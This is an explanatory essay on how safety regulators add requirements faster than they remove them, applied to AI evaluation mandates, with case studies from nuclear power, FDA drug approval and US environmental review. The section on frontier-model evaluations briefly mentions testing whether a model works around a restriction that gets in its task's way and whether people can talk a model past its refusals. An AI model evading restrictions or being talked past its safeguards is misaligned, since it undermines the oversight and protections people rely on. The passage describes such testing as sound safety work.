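# Preventing requirement ratchets in AI safety regulation without weakening protection

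## What a requirement ratchet is and how to recognise one

A requirement ratchet occurs when a safety regulator adds requirements more readily than it removes them, so that the cost of the rules grows faster than the risk falls. The name comes from the ratchet wrench, which swings back and forth but only tightens the bolt. The physicist Bernard Cohen used the image in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), a chapter on why American reactors became so expensive. Cohen complained that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept early requirements in force even after experience had shown them to be stricter than necessary. Cohen agreed that regulators should change their rules as they learn, but argued that they should loosen some as well as tighten others. Cohen wrote as an advocate of nuclear power, so this verdict on the Commission needs checking against other evidence, though the definition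 doesn't depend on it.

The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, as governments have begun to require companies to test their most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). Required tests are easy to add, and if nobody ever removes any, developers and regulators could end up spending most of their effort on tests that no longer teach them anything. Mistaking a working protection for a ratchet and removing it would be at least as serious, because people could get hurt. The definition of a ratchet therefore has to be narrow enough that a regime can fall outside it.

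### Two conditions

A regime has a requirement ratchet when both of these hold:

1. Adding a requirement is easier than removing one.
2. Each further unit of risk reduction costs more than the last, and nothing in the regime checks the rise.

Rising costs are normal. A sensible regulator adopts the cheap and effective measures first, so the remaining measures cost more for each unit of harm they prevent. The problem arises when nobody compares the cost of preventing the next unit of harm with the benefit, or when those who do compare them have no power to stop further requirements. A formal check can also have little effect. According to Cohen, the Commission did try to weigh costs against safety benefits, but its staff privately conceded that their cost estimates were crude and more often than not too low.

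The first condition is that requirements get added but not removed, which people easily confuse with slowness in general. If adding and removing are equally hard, the rulebook freezes rather than ratchets. American agencies must go through long procedures to issue a rule, and many scholars treat the resulting rigidity as a fault. Nielson (2023) argues that it has an overlooked benefit, because a rule that an agency cannot change quickly can be valuable when the agency wants to encourage future conduct as well as regulate what already exists. For example, a company deciding whether to build a testing laboratory would like to know that the duty to test will still stand in five years.

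Several things can be mistaken for a ratchet, including strict limits and a large volume of rules. A strict limit is not a ratchet if the regulator sets it on the first day and leaves it unchanged for thirty years. On volume, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reports that the US Code of Federal Regulations had over 170,000 pages in 2012 and links the growing quantity of rules to growing harm to people and the economy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* gives a similar page count and adds that agencies issue thousands of rules a year and seldom remove old ones. The page count is not relevant to either condition for a ratchet, but the finding that agencies keep adding rules and seldom remove them is relevant to the first.

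A rulebook can be large without being the product of a ratchet. Car safety in the United States rests on hundreds of federal standards, covering areas such as lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* explains that regulators divided one large problem, deaths and injuries on the road, into parts and wrote rules for each. The number of rules depends on how the regulator divided the problem, so it is weak evidence of whether the latest rule was worth having. *Rules as data* (Damonte and Bazzan, 2024) makes the general point that a flawed measure can overstate or understate how severe a problem is.

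*The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee, 2019) uses the phrase in a related sense, for health care regulation that leads to more regulation. That is a claim about why rules multiply, and each of those rules could still be worth its cost.

### Four rules and two hazards

To illustrate the second condition, suppose a technology causes 100 units of expected harm a year, and a regulator adopts four rules in order, A to D. The last column shows the results if the hazard turns out to be ten times larger, at 1,000 units, and each rule still removes the same share of it at the same cost.

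| Rule | Yearly cost | Harm removed | Cost per unit removed | Cost per unit, hazard ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| D | 80 | 1 | 80 | 8 |

For the smaller hazard, the four rules together cost 150 and remove 76 units, an average of about 2 per unit. Rules A and B remove 70 of those units at a cost of 30. Rules C and D remove the other 6 at a cost of 120, so four fifths of the money buys about 8% of the protection. The definition uses the cost of the next unit rather than the average across the whole programme because a regime with two cost-effective early rules can contain a lot of waste before its average looks bad.

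Whether D is a mistake depends on how much it is worth to avoid a unit of harm. If the public would pay up to 10 per unit, A, B and C are worth their cost and D costs far too much. Even then, adopting D is only one expensive error. It becomes part of a ratchet if the regulator learns what D achieves, cannot or will not withdraw it, and then adopts a rule E that costs 800 per unit.

If the hazard were ten times larger, Rule D would remove 10 units instead of 1 and cost 8 per unit, the same as C in the first case. Anyone who thought C worth having in the first case should accept D in the second. The four rules and the order in which the regulator adopted them are the same in both cases, so a list of rules alone cannot show a ratchet. If the regulator added D after discovering the larger hazard, an outsider would see the rulebook grow and the compliance bill more than double, from 70 to 150,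 even though adding D was good regulation.

Often nobody knows which hazard is real. If the regulator gives the larger hazard a probability *p*, rule D removes 1 + 9*p* units on average and costs 80 / (1 + 9*p*) per unit removed. With a limit of 10 per unit, D is worth having only when *p* is at least 7/9, or about 78%. With a limit of 20, a probability of one in three is enough. Two people can agree about what D costs and what it does but disagree about keeping it, because one of them thinks the technology is more dangerous or places more value on preventing harm. Much of the disagreement over AI rules probably arises for these reasons.

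The example is tidier than real regulation, where rules overlap. Rule C may remove only 5 units because Rule B already catches most of what C would have caught, so repealing B would increase C's contribution. The figures in the table hold for one order of adoption, so a regulator can't safely repeal the worst-looking rules all at once without working out how each repeal affects the remaining rules.

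Compliance costs can also rise without any change to a rule's text. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of AI bills that impose extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators meant the threshold to cover a few of the largest models, but it covers many more as ordinary progress increases the computing power used in training.

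To recognise a ratchet, we need a record over time of which requirements the regulator added and withdrew, on what evidence, what each one cost, how much risk each one removed, and whether the hazard itself was growing. Few regimes keep such a record. Costs are usually easier to reconstruct than safety effects, and it is tempting to measure the costs and assume the safety effects. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measures the burden of nuclear regulation on American plants and rightly treats its effect on their safety as a separate matter to investigate.

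### One duty written in three forms

How a requirement can grow depends partly on how it is written. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene, which can be its actions, its outputs or its planning. Suppose a legislature wants to stop an AI model from helping people break into the control systems of power stations. It could write that requirement in any of the following ways.

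- **Prescriptive rule.** Before release, the developer must run version 3 of a named set of 400 hacking tasks under a published protocol, and must install a specified filter on the model's answers.
- **Performance-based rule.** When skilled testers try to get such help from the released model, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 may succeed. The developer chooses how to get there.
- **Management-based rule.** The developer must work out how its model could help such an attacker, write a plan for testing and reducing each of those risks, follow the plan, and revise it when the model or the evidence changes.

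The forms differ in what counts as a breach. Under the definitions in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a firm breaches the first by breaking a detailed instruction, the second by missing the required result, and the third by failing to produce a plan or keep to it.

In everyday use, the labels are looser than this. The National Academies found that some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that require a firm to run a management programme. It also observed that a management-based rule is itself prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since it dictates how a firm manages itself. "Prescriptive" tends to have negative connotations and "performance-based" positive ones, so it helps to check what a rule requires before trusting its label. Testing appears in all three versions of the power-station duty. It is the duty itself in the first, the way to check compliance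 in the second, and something the developer designs in the third.

Performance-based requirements are hard to write for general-purpose AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept that regulators can test an AI-assisted car brake in the same way as any other brake. But a model that drafts text, writes software and answers medical questions has no single output to measure, and its potential harms may be too many or too ill-defined for an outside regulator to monitor. They favour management-based duties: documenting what the system is for and how it might fail, setting procedures to find and reduce risks, and possibly "red-teaming", in which testers attack the system like an adversary. They would make these duties heavier where the potential harm is greater, and would still allow a specific instruction where the right response is obvious, such as directing a user who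 asks about self-harm to a crisis line.

Any of these forms can ratchet, though the growth shows in different places. Prescriptive rules get longer, which is easy to see. A performance-based rule can tighten through a change to a single number, such as from one success in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and meeting the new number can cost much more. A management-based rule may stay one paragraph long for a decade while the company's plan grows from twenty pages to two thousand, because an auditor asks for more each year and no manager wants to approve a deletion.

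Growing detail alone does not show that a regime is a ratchet either. Schuett and colleagues compare a broad principle, that the most capable systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must evaluate them under a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and probably becoming more specific as regulators learn. A regime that followed this advice would add detail on purpose. It would be a ratchet only if the detail stayed after it stopped being useful and the cost of each further gain kept rising unchecked.

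### Frontier models and their evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can leave the class without changing if others overtake it. The models covered by a duty on "frontier" models therefore change as the field advances, unless the law fixes the class some other way.

An evaluation is a test of such a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it works around a restriction that gets in the way of its task. Others test its safeguards by having people try to talk the model past its refusals and recording how often they succeed. An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to run tests like these, commission them from someone else, or submit to them.

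Running an evaluation gives the developer evidence about a model but does not make the model safer. The evidence lowers risk only if somebody understands it and acts on it by repairing the fault, adding a safeguard, restricting who may use the model, or holding back the release. Coglianese and Lazer draw much the same distinction for regulation in general. Gathering information is a necessary step in managing a risk, but a management-based rule also makes the firm build plans and procedures on what it has gathered. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing the road at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more night-time testing, which could have averted the crash. The testing could have done so only if the company had made changes in response to the results.

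The regulator must also be able to understand the results. Dickinson and Frazier, who are generally sceptical of AI legislation, argue that a law requiring audits and technical assessments without paying for the expertise to judge them produces only the appearance of oversight. They mostly recommend legislating less, but their point equally supports funding the regulator.

This gives a rough way to measure a test in the same units as rules A to D. Suppose one new model in ten has a fault that would cause 50 units of harm, and a test costing 8 catches four in five of these faults. If the developer repairs whatever the test finds, each test prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 units of harm on average, at a cost of 2 per unit. If the developer files the result and releases the model anyway, the test prevents nothing and still costs 8. If developers learn to avoid the fault, so that only one model in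 a thousand has it, the same test prevents 0.04 units on average, at a cost of 200 per unit. A good test can therefore become a poor one even if the test stays the same and the people who required it made no mistake.

In that last case, developers may be avoiding the fault because they know the test is coming, and the fault may return if the regulator drops the test. Coglianese and Lazer allow for an effect of this kind when they treat some disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because having to report a risk can make managers pay attention to it. Two hundred passes in a row don't show whether the test is useless or is the reason that nobody fails, so a regulator who wants to know has to find out what developers do differently because the test exists.

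## Why safety rules are easier to add than to remove

A regulator may find out that a required test no longer teaches anyone anything, and keep it anyway. People who expect regulators to behave this way usually give four reasons:

1. The public blames regulators for accidents it can see, and seldom for benefits that never arrive.
2. Accidents lead quickly to new rules, and no comparable event leads to their removal.
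3. Regulators don't pay for the rules they write, and some firms and consultants profit from them.
4. Courts penalise agencies for leaving something out, so agencies put more in.

Any one of these would make requirements easier to add than to remove, so the argument can hold even if one premise is false. Only the third helps much to explain why nobody checks the rising cost, which is the other half of a ratchet.

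### Blame for visible harm

Drug approval shows how blame can be lopsided even though approving a bad drug and holding back a good one can both kill. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Doctors and families can trace the harm from a dangerous drug to the FDA's decision to approve it. But when the agency holds back a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and few of their relatives ever learn that a treatment was waiting. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug.

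Schmidt had his own critics to answer, but outside scholars describe the same pressure. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, thinks its main concern is its reputation. In Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he says approvals take a long time because the agency wants to avoid "visible mistakes", which would make doctors and patients lose confidence in new drugs. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) calls approval "reputationally irreversible". The FDA can recall a drug, but recalling it means admitting the error and may further damage the agency's reputation. Because the FDA can always approve a drug later, it gains something by waiting for more information. Even *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book on the FDA in Issues in Science and Technology, describes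 a similar instinct to delay products that make the regulator uneasy.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, express this as a formula. Suppose a drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival by *i* and its side effects lower it by *r*. Someone who cares only about survival should accept the drug whenever *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one multiplies *r* by a weight *w* greater than 1, and accepts the drug only if *i* is greater than *wr*. If *i* is 15% and *r* is 10%, a regulator with a *w* above 1.5 would reject the drug. Among 1,000 such patients, the drug would have saved 150 and killed 100, so rejecting it loses 50 lives on balance. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favor setting *w* at 1, and they argue that the FDA acts as if it were higher.

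Part of the FDA's delay apparently came from a shortage of people to read the files, not from caution over blame. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the agency added.

The FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. Its usual statistical standard accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The FDA's standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment and for which the calculated threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, but too lax for prostate cancer, where it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.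 Fear of blame should push every threshold in the same direction, so these results look more like one conventional number applied to very different diseases.

People who suffer from delay can also make themselves visible. Carpenter told the Gazette that asthma drugs take longer to approve than arthritis drugs, even though asthma kills more people, because arthritis patients are older, richer and more politically active. AIDS patients are the best-known example. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which is sharply critical of the agency, acknowledges that officials faced some consequences from these patients for withholding drugs, but maintains that the consequences were small.

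The drug studies show that regulators are cautious about individual products, which could be true even if the rulebook never grew. They suggest a ratchet only if we assume that an official deciding whether to drop a requirement faces the same incentives as one deciding whether to approve a drug. That seems likely, since people will remember who dropped the requirement if something goes wrong, and nobody will notice the money saved if nothing does. But it is an inference, and drug approval is only indirect evidence for it.

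### Rules after accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved staff from licensing to the emergency and to a review of its rules, which paused licensing until February 1980. In 1980 the Commission published a long action plan with new requirements for operator training, control rooms, instruments and emergency planning. Many were backfits, meaning new requirements for plants it had already approved. No opposite event could have prompted the Commission to remove requirements on this scale, because a plant that runs for ten years without needing one of its safety devices doesn't make the news.

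The response to Three Mile Island was fast, but that does not make it a mistake. The operators had misread what was happening, partly because an indicator light led them to think that an open valve had closed, so better training and instruments were reasonable lessons. An accident draws attention to a hazard, but it also provides information about it, and a sensible regulator would act on that information even without press coverage.

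The timing is a bigger problem for the premise. Benson dates the surge in American nuclear requirements to about 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. One of Benson's measures is the number of regulatory guides, in which the agency's staff explain how to satisfy the rules. New guides peaked at 36 in 1973 and revisions at 30 in 1978, and both fell in 1979. The count is imperfect, since many early guides explained existing rules and the Commission imposed much of its response to the accident by other means. Still, no accident prompted one of the largest backfits of the decade, the criteria for emergency core cooling systems. Scientists had publicly criticised the existing systems, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, responded with hearings that produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony.

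Removal also happens without a dramatic trigger. The Commission's staff withdrew many guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010, and Benson's impression is that they did so in routine reviews. These withdrawals don't necessarily show that requirements loosened. The guides were never binding, and staff could withdraw one because a regulation or an industry code had taken over its contents, leaving the plant owner with just as much to do.

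Accidents and scares in one country can also raise requirements in others. A reader of the blog Roots of Progress quotes the energy economist Gordon MacKerron, who wrote in 1992 of an international "ratcheting effect" in reactor design. Once the country that developed a reactor tightens its standards, governments elsewhere find it hard to defend lower standards for a similar design. They may then adopt a requirement without asking whether it is worth the cost at home.

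### Who pays and who profits

Regulators spend little of their own money when they ask for more evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) doubts whether drug-style licensing would suit frontier models, and points out that the main cost of such a system is the experiments companies must run before the agency decides. One more study gives the agency another file to read, but it can require another year of trials from the company.

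Regulators are under pressure to consider costs, because companies complain, legislators listen to them, and many agencies must estimate costs before they issue a rule. But an official has to be told about costs that a company feels directly, and the company has reason to exaggerate them.

A stronger claim is that established firms keep rules in place because the rules hinder their competitors. Larger companies do get their drugs approved faster, but the 2004 study by Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues found no consistent evidence that political influence was the reason. The study covered 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and used data on lobbying budgets and other signs of political influence. Up to 70% of the large firms' advantage came from two other sources: reviewers already knew these firms from earlier applications, and the firms tended to be among the first to offer a drug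 for a given disease, when patients were pressing hardest for one.

Incumbents can therefore benefit from a demanding system without having lobbied for it. They might defend it later, but a study of approval times cannot establish whether they do. Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes create compliance regimes with their own constituencies. This is plausible, since a consultant who sells a required audit has a reason to want it kept, but they don't measure how often such groups have blocked a repeal. Companies can also benefit from a less burdensome system. Drug companies, for example, were among the intended beneficiaries of the 1992 law that made the FDA work faster.

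### Courts and the growth of environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before approving a project with significant effects on the environment. The Act requires the agency to examine the harm a project may do, but does not limit that harm. An opponent who sues under the Act therefore has to show that the agency overlooked something, so the agency's safest defence is to have covered everything.

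The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, found that final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. Dickinson and Frazier estimate that a typical statement costs $250,000 to $2 million. That is small compared with the price of a railway or a power station, so the delay probably costs more than preparing the statement. They also quote the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as saying that little is known about the costs and benefits of these reviews. The same office has reported that fewer than 1% of reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act involve a full statement.

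A court ruling can change what an agency does. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own impact statements instead of relying on the utility's. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. Benson calculates that construction permits took an average of 14 months if they were issued before the ruling, 40 months if the application was under review at the time, and 33 months if it was filed afterwards. Review times had begun to climb in the late 1960s, so the ruling did not cause the whole increase.

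Objections can also delay a project even when they fail. Benson summarises a 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to reactor permits. Yet reviews took about 11 months longer where opponents had questioned the plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents, and about 6 months longer where they had questioned its compliance with the environmental Act. Cohen concluded that opponents' purely procedural manoeuvres mostly failed, and that the delays came from the staff's own uncertainty about real safety questions. If so, much of the added paperwork came from staff working through problems that deserved attention.

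Congress and the Supreme Court have since tried different remedies. In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish them. Appendices do not count toward the limit, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can move its analysis there. In May 2025 the Supreme Court addressed that fear in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The agency had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for saying too little about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail. The majority blamed intrusive court review for making agencies write ever longer statements.

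That is a judge's view of the cause, and it can now be tested. If agencies write long statements because they fear the courts, the statements, including appendices, should get shorter as agencies come to trust the ruling. If they stay long, something else is responsible, such as agency habit, state law, or the complexity of the projects.

### Other reasons for rules to accumulate

Rules may also accumulate for reasons unrelated to blame or lawsuits. Regulators may learn about more hazards. Firms may find ways around existing rules, forcing regulators to close the gaps. Or the public may want more safety as it gets richer. The rulebook would grow under all of these explanations, so growth alone cannot distinguish them. They differ more in when the rulebook would grow and in what would happen to a requirement that turned out to be useless.

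| Explanation | When requirements should increase | What should happen to a useless requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | After visible accidents, whether or not they taught anything new | It stays |
| Growing knowledge | After discoveries, including those from research and near misses | The regulator drops it |
| Evasion by firms | After firms find a way round a rule | The regulator replaces it with a broader one |
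| Growing wealth | Gradually, across many hazards at once | The regulator drops it |

The last column is the most informative. Learning should lead a regulator to remove rules as well as add them, since some of what it learns is that a precaution was unnecessary. If a regulator adds rules after bad news but ignores good news, learning alone does not explain its behavior. To apply the test, a researcher would need to take a sample of requirements that good evidence had shown to be useless and measure how many survived and for how long. None of the studies described here does this.

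The nuclear record gives some support to the learning explanation. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer to review later reported about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents a month. Benson notes that this is a correlation and does not prove that the longer review made the plant safer. But there would be no particular reason to expect this correlation if the extra scrutiny had been pure waste.

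Rising wealth explains the same record poorly, because incomes rise slowly and nuclear requirements surged within a few years. Suppose the public will pay 10 to avoid a unit of harm, and this amount grows in line with incomes at 2% a year. It would reach 20 after 35 years and 80, the cost per unit of the most expensive rule in the previous section's example, after about 105 years. However, public demand can change faster than income. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, states with more liberal politics filed many more documents in the licensing of nearby reactors, and licences took longer where states filed more. Voters who had come to distrust nuclear power may have been getting roughly what they wanted.

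Drug regulation offers a counterexample on evasion. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study that counted 150 million "off-label" mentions by American doctors in 2001, 73% of them with little or no scientific support. This gap is very large, and they observe that the FDA mostly tolerates it, although prosecutors have won large settlements from companies that promoted off-label uses.

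### What happened when the FDA loosened

The FDA has been loosening drug approval for decades, which regulators would almost never do if the four premises were as strong as they sound. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide within fixed periods, now about 10 months for standard drugs and 6 for the most important, called priority drugs. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the median time to approval fell between 1993 and 2003 from 22 months to about 12 for standard drugs, and from 14 to about 6 for priority ones. The share of new American drugs approved in the United States before any other country rose from 28% before the law to 50% after 1997. Companies must also supply less evidence than before. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed all the new drugs that the agency approved from 2016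 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study.

The law seems to have worked partly by exposing the FDA to blame for missing deadlines. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that investors, analysts and patient groups all start to complain as a deadline approaches, so missing it damages the agency's reputation. Before 1992, there was no set date after which a slow review counted as a failure. The asymmetry of blame therefore depends on what outsiders can see, which a legislature can change.

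Researchers disagree about whether the faster approvals harmed patients. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After correcting for these problems, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems.

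The withdrawal figure is especially uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Only 16 of the 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, about 3%, were withdrawn. At that rate, the 337 drugs in the 2012 analysis would include about ten withdrawals, so reclassifying two or three could change the result substantially. Even if the effect is real, the deadlines may have saved more people through earlier treatment than they harmed, as the 2012 paper acknowledges.

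Loosening can also be easy to reverse when it depends on one person. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that an FDA pilot offering faster review to selected drugs had made 22 awards, but none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. The health department says the pilot continues. The 1992 fee law, by contrast, has outlasted many commissioners because Congress has kept renewing it and the agency relies on the money. The Federal Aviation Administration has also loosened its rules, rewriting those for small aircraft in 2017.

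The asymmetry of blame is the best supported of the four premises, if we treat it as a tendency that organised patients or a public deadline can offset. The claim that accidents bring rules quickly is also well supported, but the claim that nothing prompts their removal is too strong. Regulators clearly leave most of the cost to others, but it is only plausible that consultants and incumbents keep useless rules alive. Calvert Cliffs shows that a court can force an agency to do much more work, but it is uncertain how much of the length of today's impact statements comes from fear of being sued.

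## How much regulation raised the cost of nuclear power

American nuclear power is the usual example of a requirement ratchet. Bernard Cohen's *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* reports that large reactors finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while reactors of the same size finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled over that period, so the real cost rose about 4.5-fold. Utilities abandoned every reactor they ordered after 1974. Regulators added requirements quickly during the same years, and almost everyone who has studied the period agrees that this raised the cost. They disagree about how much, and few have measured what the requirements achieved.

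### Cohen's fourfold increase

Cohen blames regulation for quadrupling the cost of a plant. According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper that Cohen cites, regulatory requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the length of piping by 50% and the length of electrical cable by 36%. Labour added more to the cost than these extra materials, which were not enough to quadruple it. From 1976 to 1988 the labour cost of a typical plant rose by 18.7% a year, compared with 7.7% for materials, and by 1987 about half of the labour cost was for engineers, supervisors and other professionals.

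The fourfold figure combines two doublings. United Engineers regularly estimated a plant's labour and material costs, and its estimate, adjusted for inflation, roughly doubled between 1971 and 1980. Construction times also grew from 7 years to 12, which Cohen thinks doubled the final cost again.

The effect of the longer construction time is exaggerated because it includes the high inflation of the late 1970s. In 1973, rising prices and interest multiplied the basic cost of an 8-year project by 1.45. At the same yearly rate, the multiplier would be about 1.4 for a 7-year project and 1.75 for a 12-year one, so the five extra years would have raised the total cost by only about a quarter. The doubling in labour and materials is better supported, but Cohen attributes all of it to regulation.

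Other figures in the same chapter give reason to doubt that. United Engineers made separate estimates for typical nuclear plants, a small group of the cheapest nuclear plants, and coal plants. The last two columns below apply the yearly growth rates over 12 years, with general inflation at 5.7% a year.

| Type of plant | Yearly cost growth, 1976–1988 | Growth over 12 years | Growth after inflation |
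|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear | 13.6% | 4.62 times | 2.37 times |
| Cheapest nuclear | 8.4% | 2.63 times | 1.35 times |
| Coal | 7.7% | 2.44 times | 1.25 times |

The cheapest nuclear plants faced the same federal rules as the others, yet their costs rose only slightly faster than those of coal plants. This comparison probably understates the effect of regulation, because United Engineers chose these plants for their low cost, coal plants had to meet new pollution rules, and regulators had already added many nuclear requirements before 1976. But it shows that the rules alone did not determine what a plant cost. Cohen attributes the difference to some builders coping much better than others when the rules changed during construction.

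### How a rule change during construction adds cost

Meeting a new requirement costs much more after the concrete has set. Cohen describes crews chipping out concrete to make room for new equipment, and pipefitters standing idle for hours while engineers at head office decided whether a pipe could be moved a few inches. Some builders added features that nobody had asked for, in case a later rule required them.

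Suppose a utility has spent $800 million of a planned $1 billion when the regulator requires stronger pipe supports. They would have cost $10 million as part of the original design. Installing them now delays the plant by a year, and the utility pays:

- $10 million for the supports
- $30 million to remove finished work and rebuild it
- $60 million to keep engineers, supervisors and idle crews on the site for another year
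- $80 million in interest, at 10%, on the $800 million it has already spent

The total is $180 million, or 18 times the original cost, for the same supports. A good manager might do the work alongside other jobs and avoid most of the delay, so the same rule can cost two utilities very different amounts. The longer the plant takes to build, the more likely regulators are to issue another rule before it opens.

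The interest cost of a delay depends on how much the utility has already borrowed. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calculates that a year's delay to a $10 billion project costs about $700 million at an interest rate of 7%. That is about right for a plant that is nearly finished. But Pielke applies this figure to extra years of review before construction starts, when the utility has spent only a small part of the money, so those years cost much less.

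### Attempts to isolate the effect of regulation

Economists usually compare plants by their "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it overnight and pay no interest. In the example above, the overnight cost rises by $100 million, which excludes the $80 million of interest.

Some researchers tried to measure the effect of regulation while the plants were still under construction. Paik and Schriver studied in a 1980 paper how it affected capital costs and the need for manual labour, and Bowlby, Paik and Schriver wrote a related report with funding from the Departments of Energy and Labor. Komanoff, an energy analyst and critic of nuclear power, compared nuclear plants with coal plants in the 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, using regressions on 46 nuclear and 116 coal units completed in the 1970s. The comparison is useful because builders of both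 faced the same inflation and interest rates. Komanoff recalled in Multinational Monitor (1986) that an earlier team from Harvard and MIT had found nuclear costs rising two to three times as fast as coal costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

Komanoff's *Dismal Science Meets The (Mal)practice of Nuclear Power* attributes a sixfold rise in real nuclear costs to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors and to closer regulatory surveillance. Komanoff and Cohen therefore agreed that safety demands had made reactors expensive, although they took opposite sides on nuclear power. But Komanoff's explanation does not separate what regulators required from what engineers would have added anyway.

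It is hard to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of rising costs using American data alone. Komanoff counted 21 regulatory guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978, and Pielke uses this rise as evidence of the growing burden. But a count that rises every year will correlate with anything else that rises every year, including reactor size and the difficulty of finding experienced workers. Benson left the guides out of the regressions for this reason, since plants going through licensing at the same time faced the same guides.

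*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of American reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The later group made up about a third of the American fleet, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research organisation where Lovering and Nordhaus worked.

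Overnight cost excludes interest, so interest cannot explain the 2.8-fold difference. But overnight cost includes the wages of idle crews and the cost of correcting a builder's own mistakes, so regulation may not explain all of the difference. Even Cohen thought the improvements prompted by the accident added only a few percent. The two estimates are compatible if the disruption cost far more than the improvements.

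Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that leaving out interest hides one of the main costs of slow construction. They agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new requirements, but note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it. They also complain that Lovering and colleagues had not released their data, so nobody could check the results.

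In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* used the same data to argue that regulation raised American costs in two steps, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 and after Three Mile Island. Reactors finished under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more on average and took over two years longer. However, a steady rise in costs would also produce a higher average after 1971, so this comparison doesn't show a step. The essay also links the ruling to requirements, such as those on operator training and control-room indicators, that seem to be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's response to Three Mile Island.

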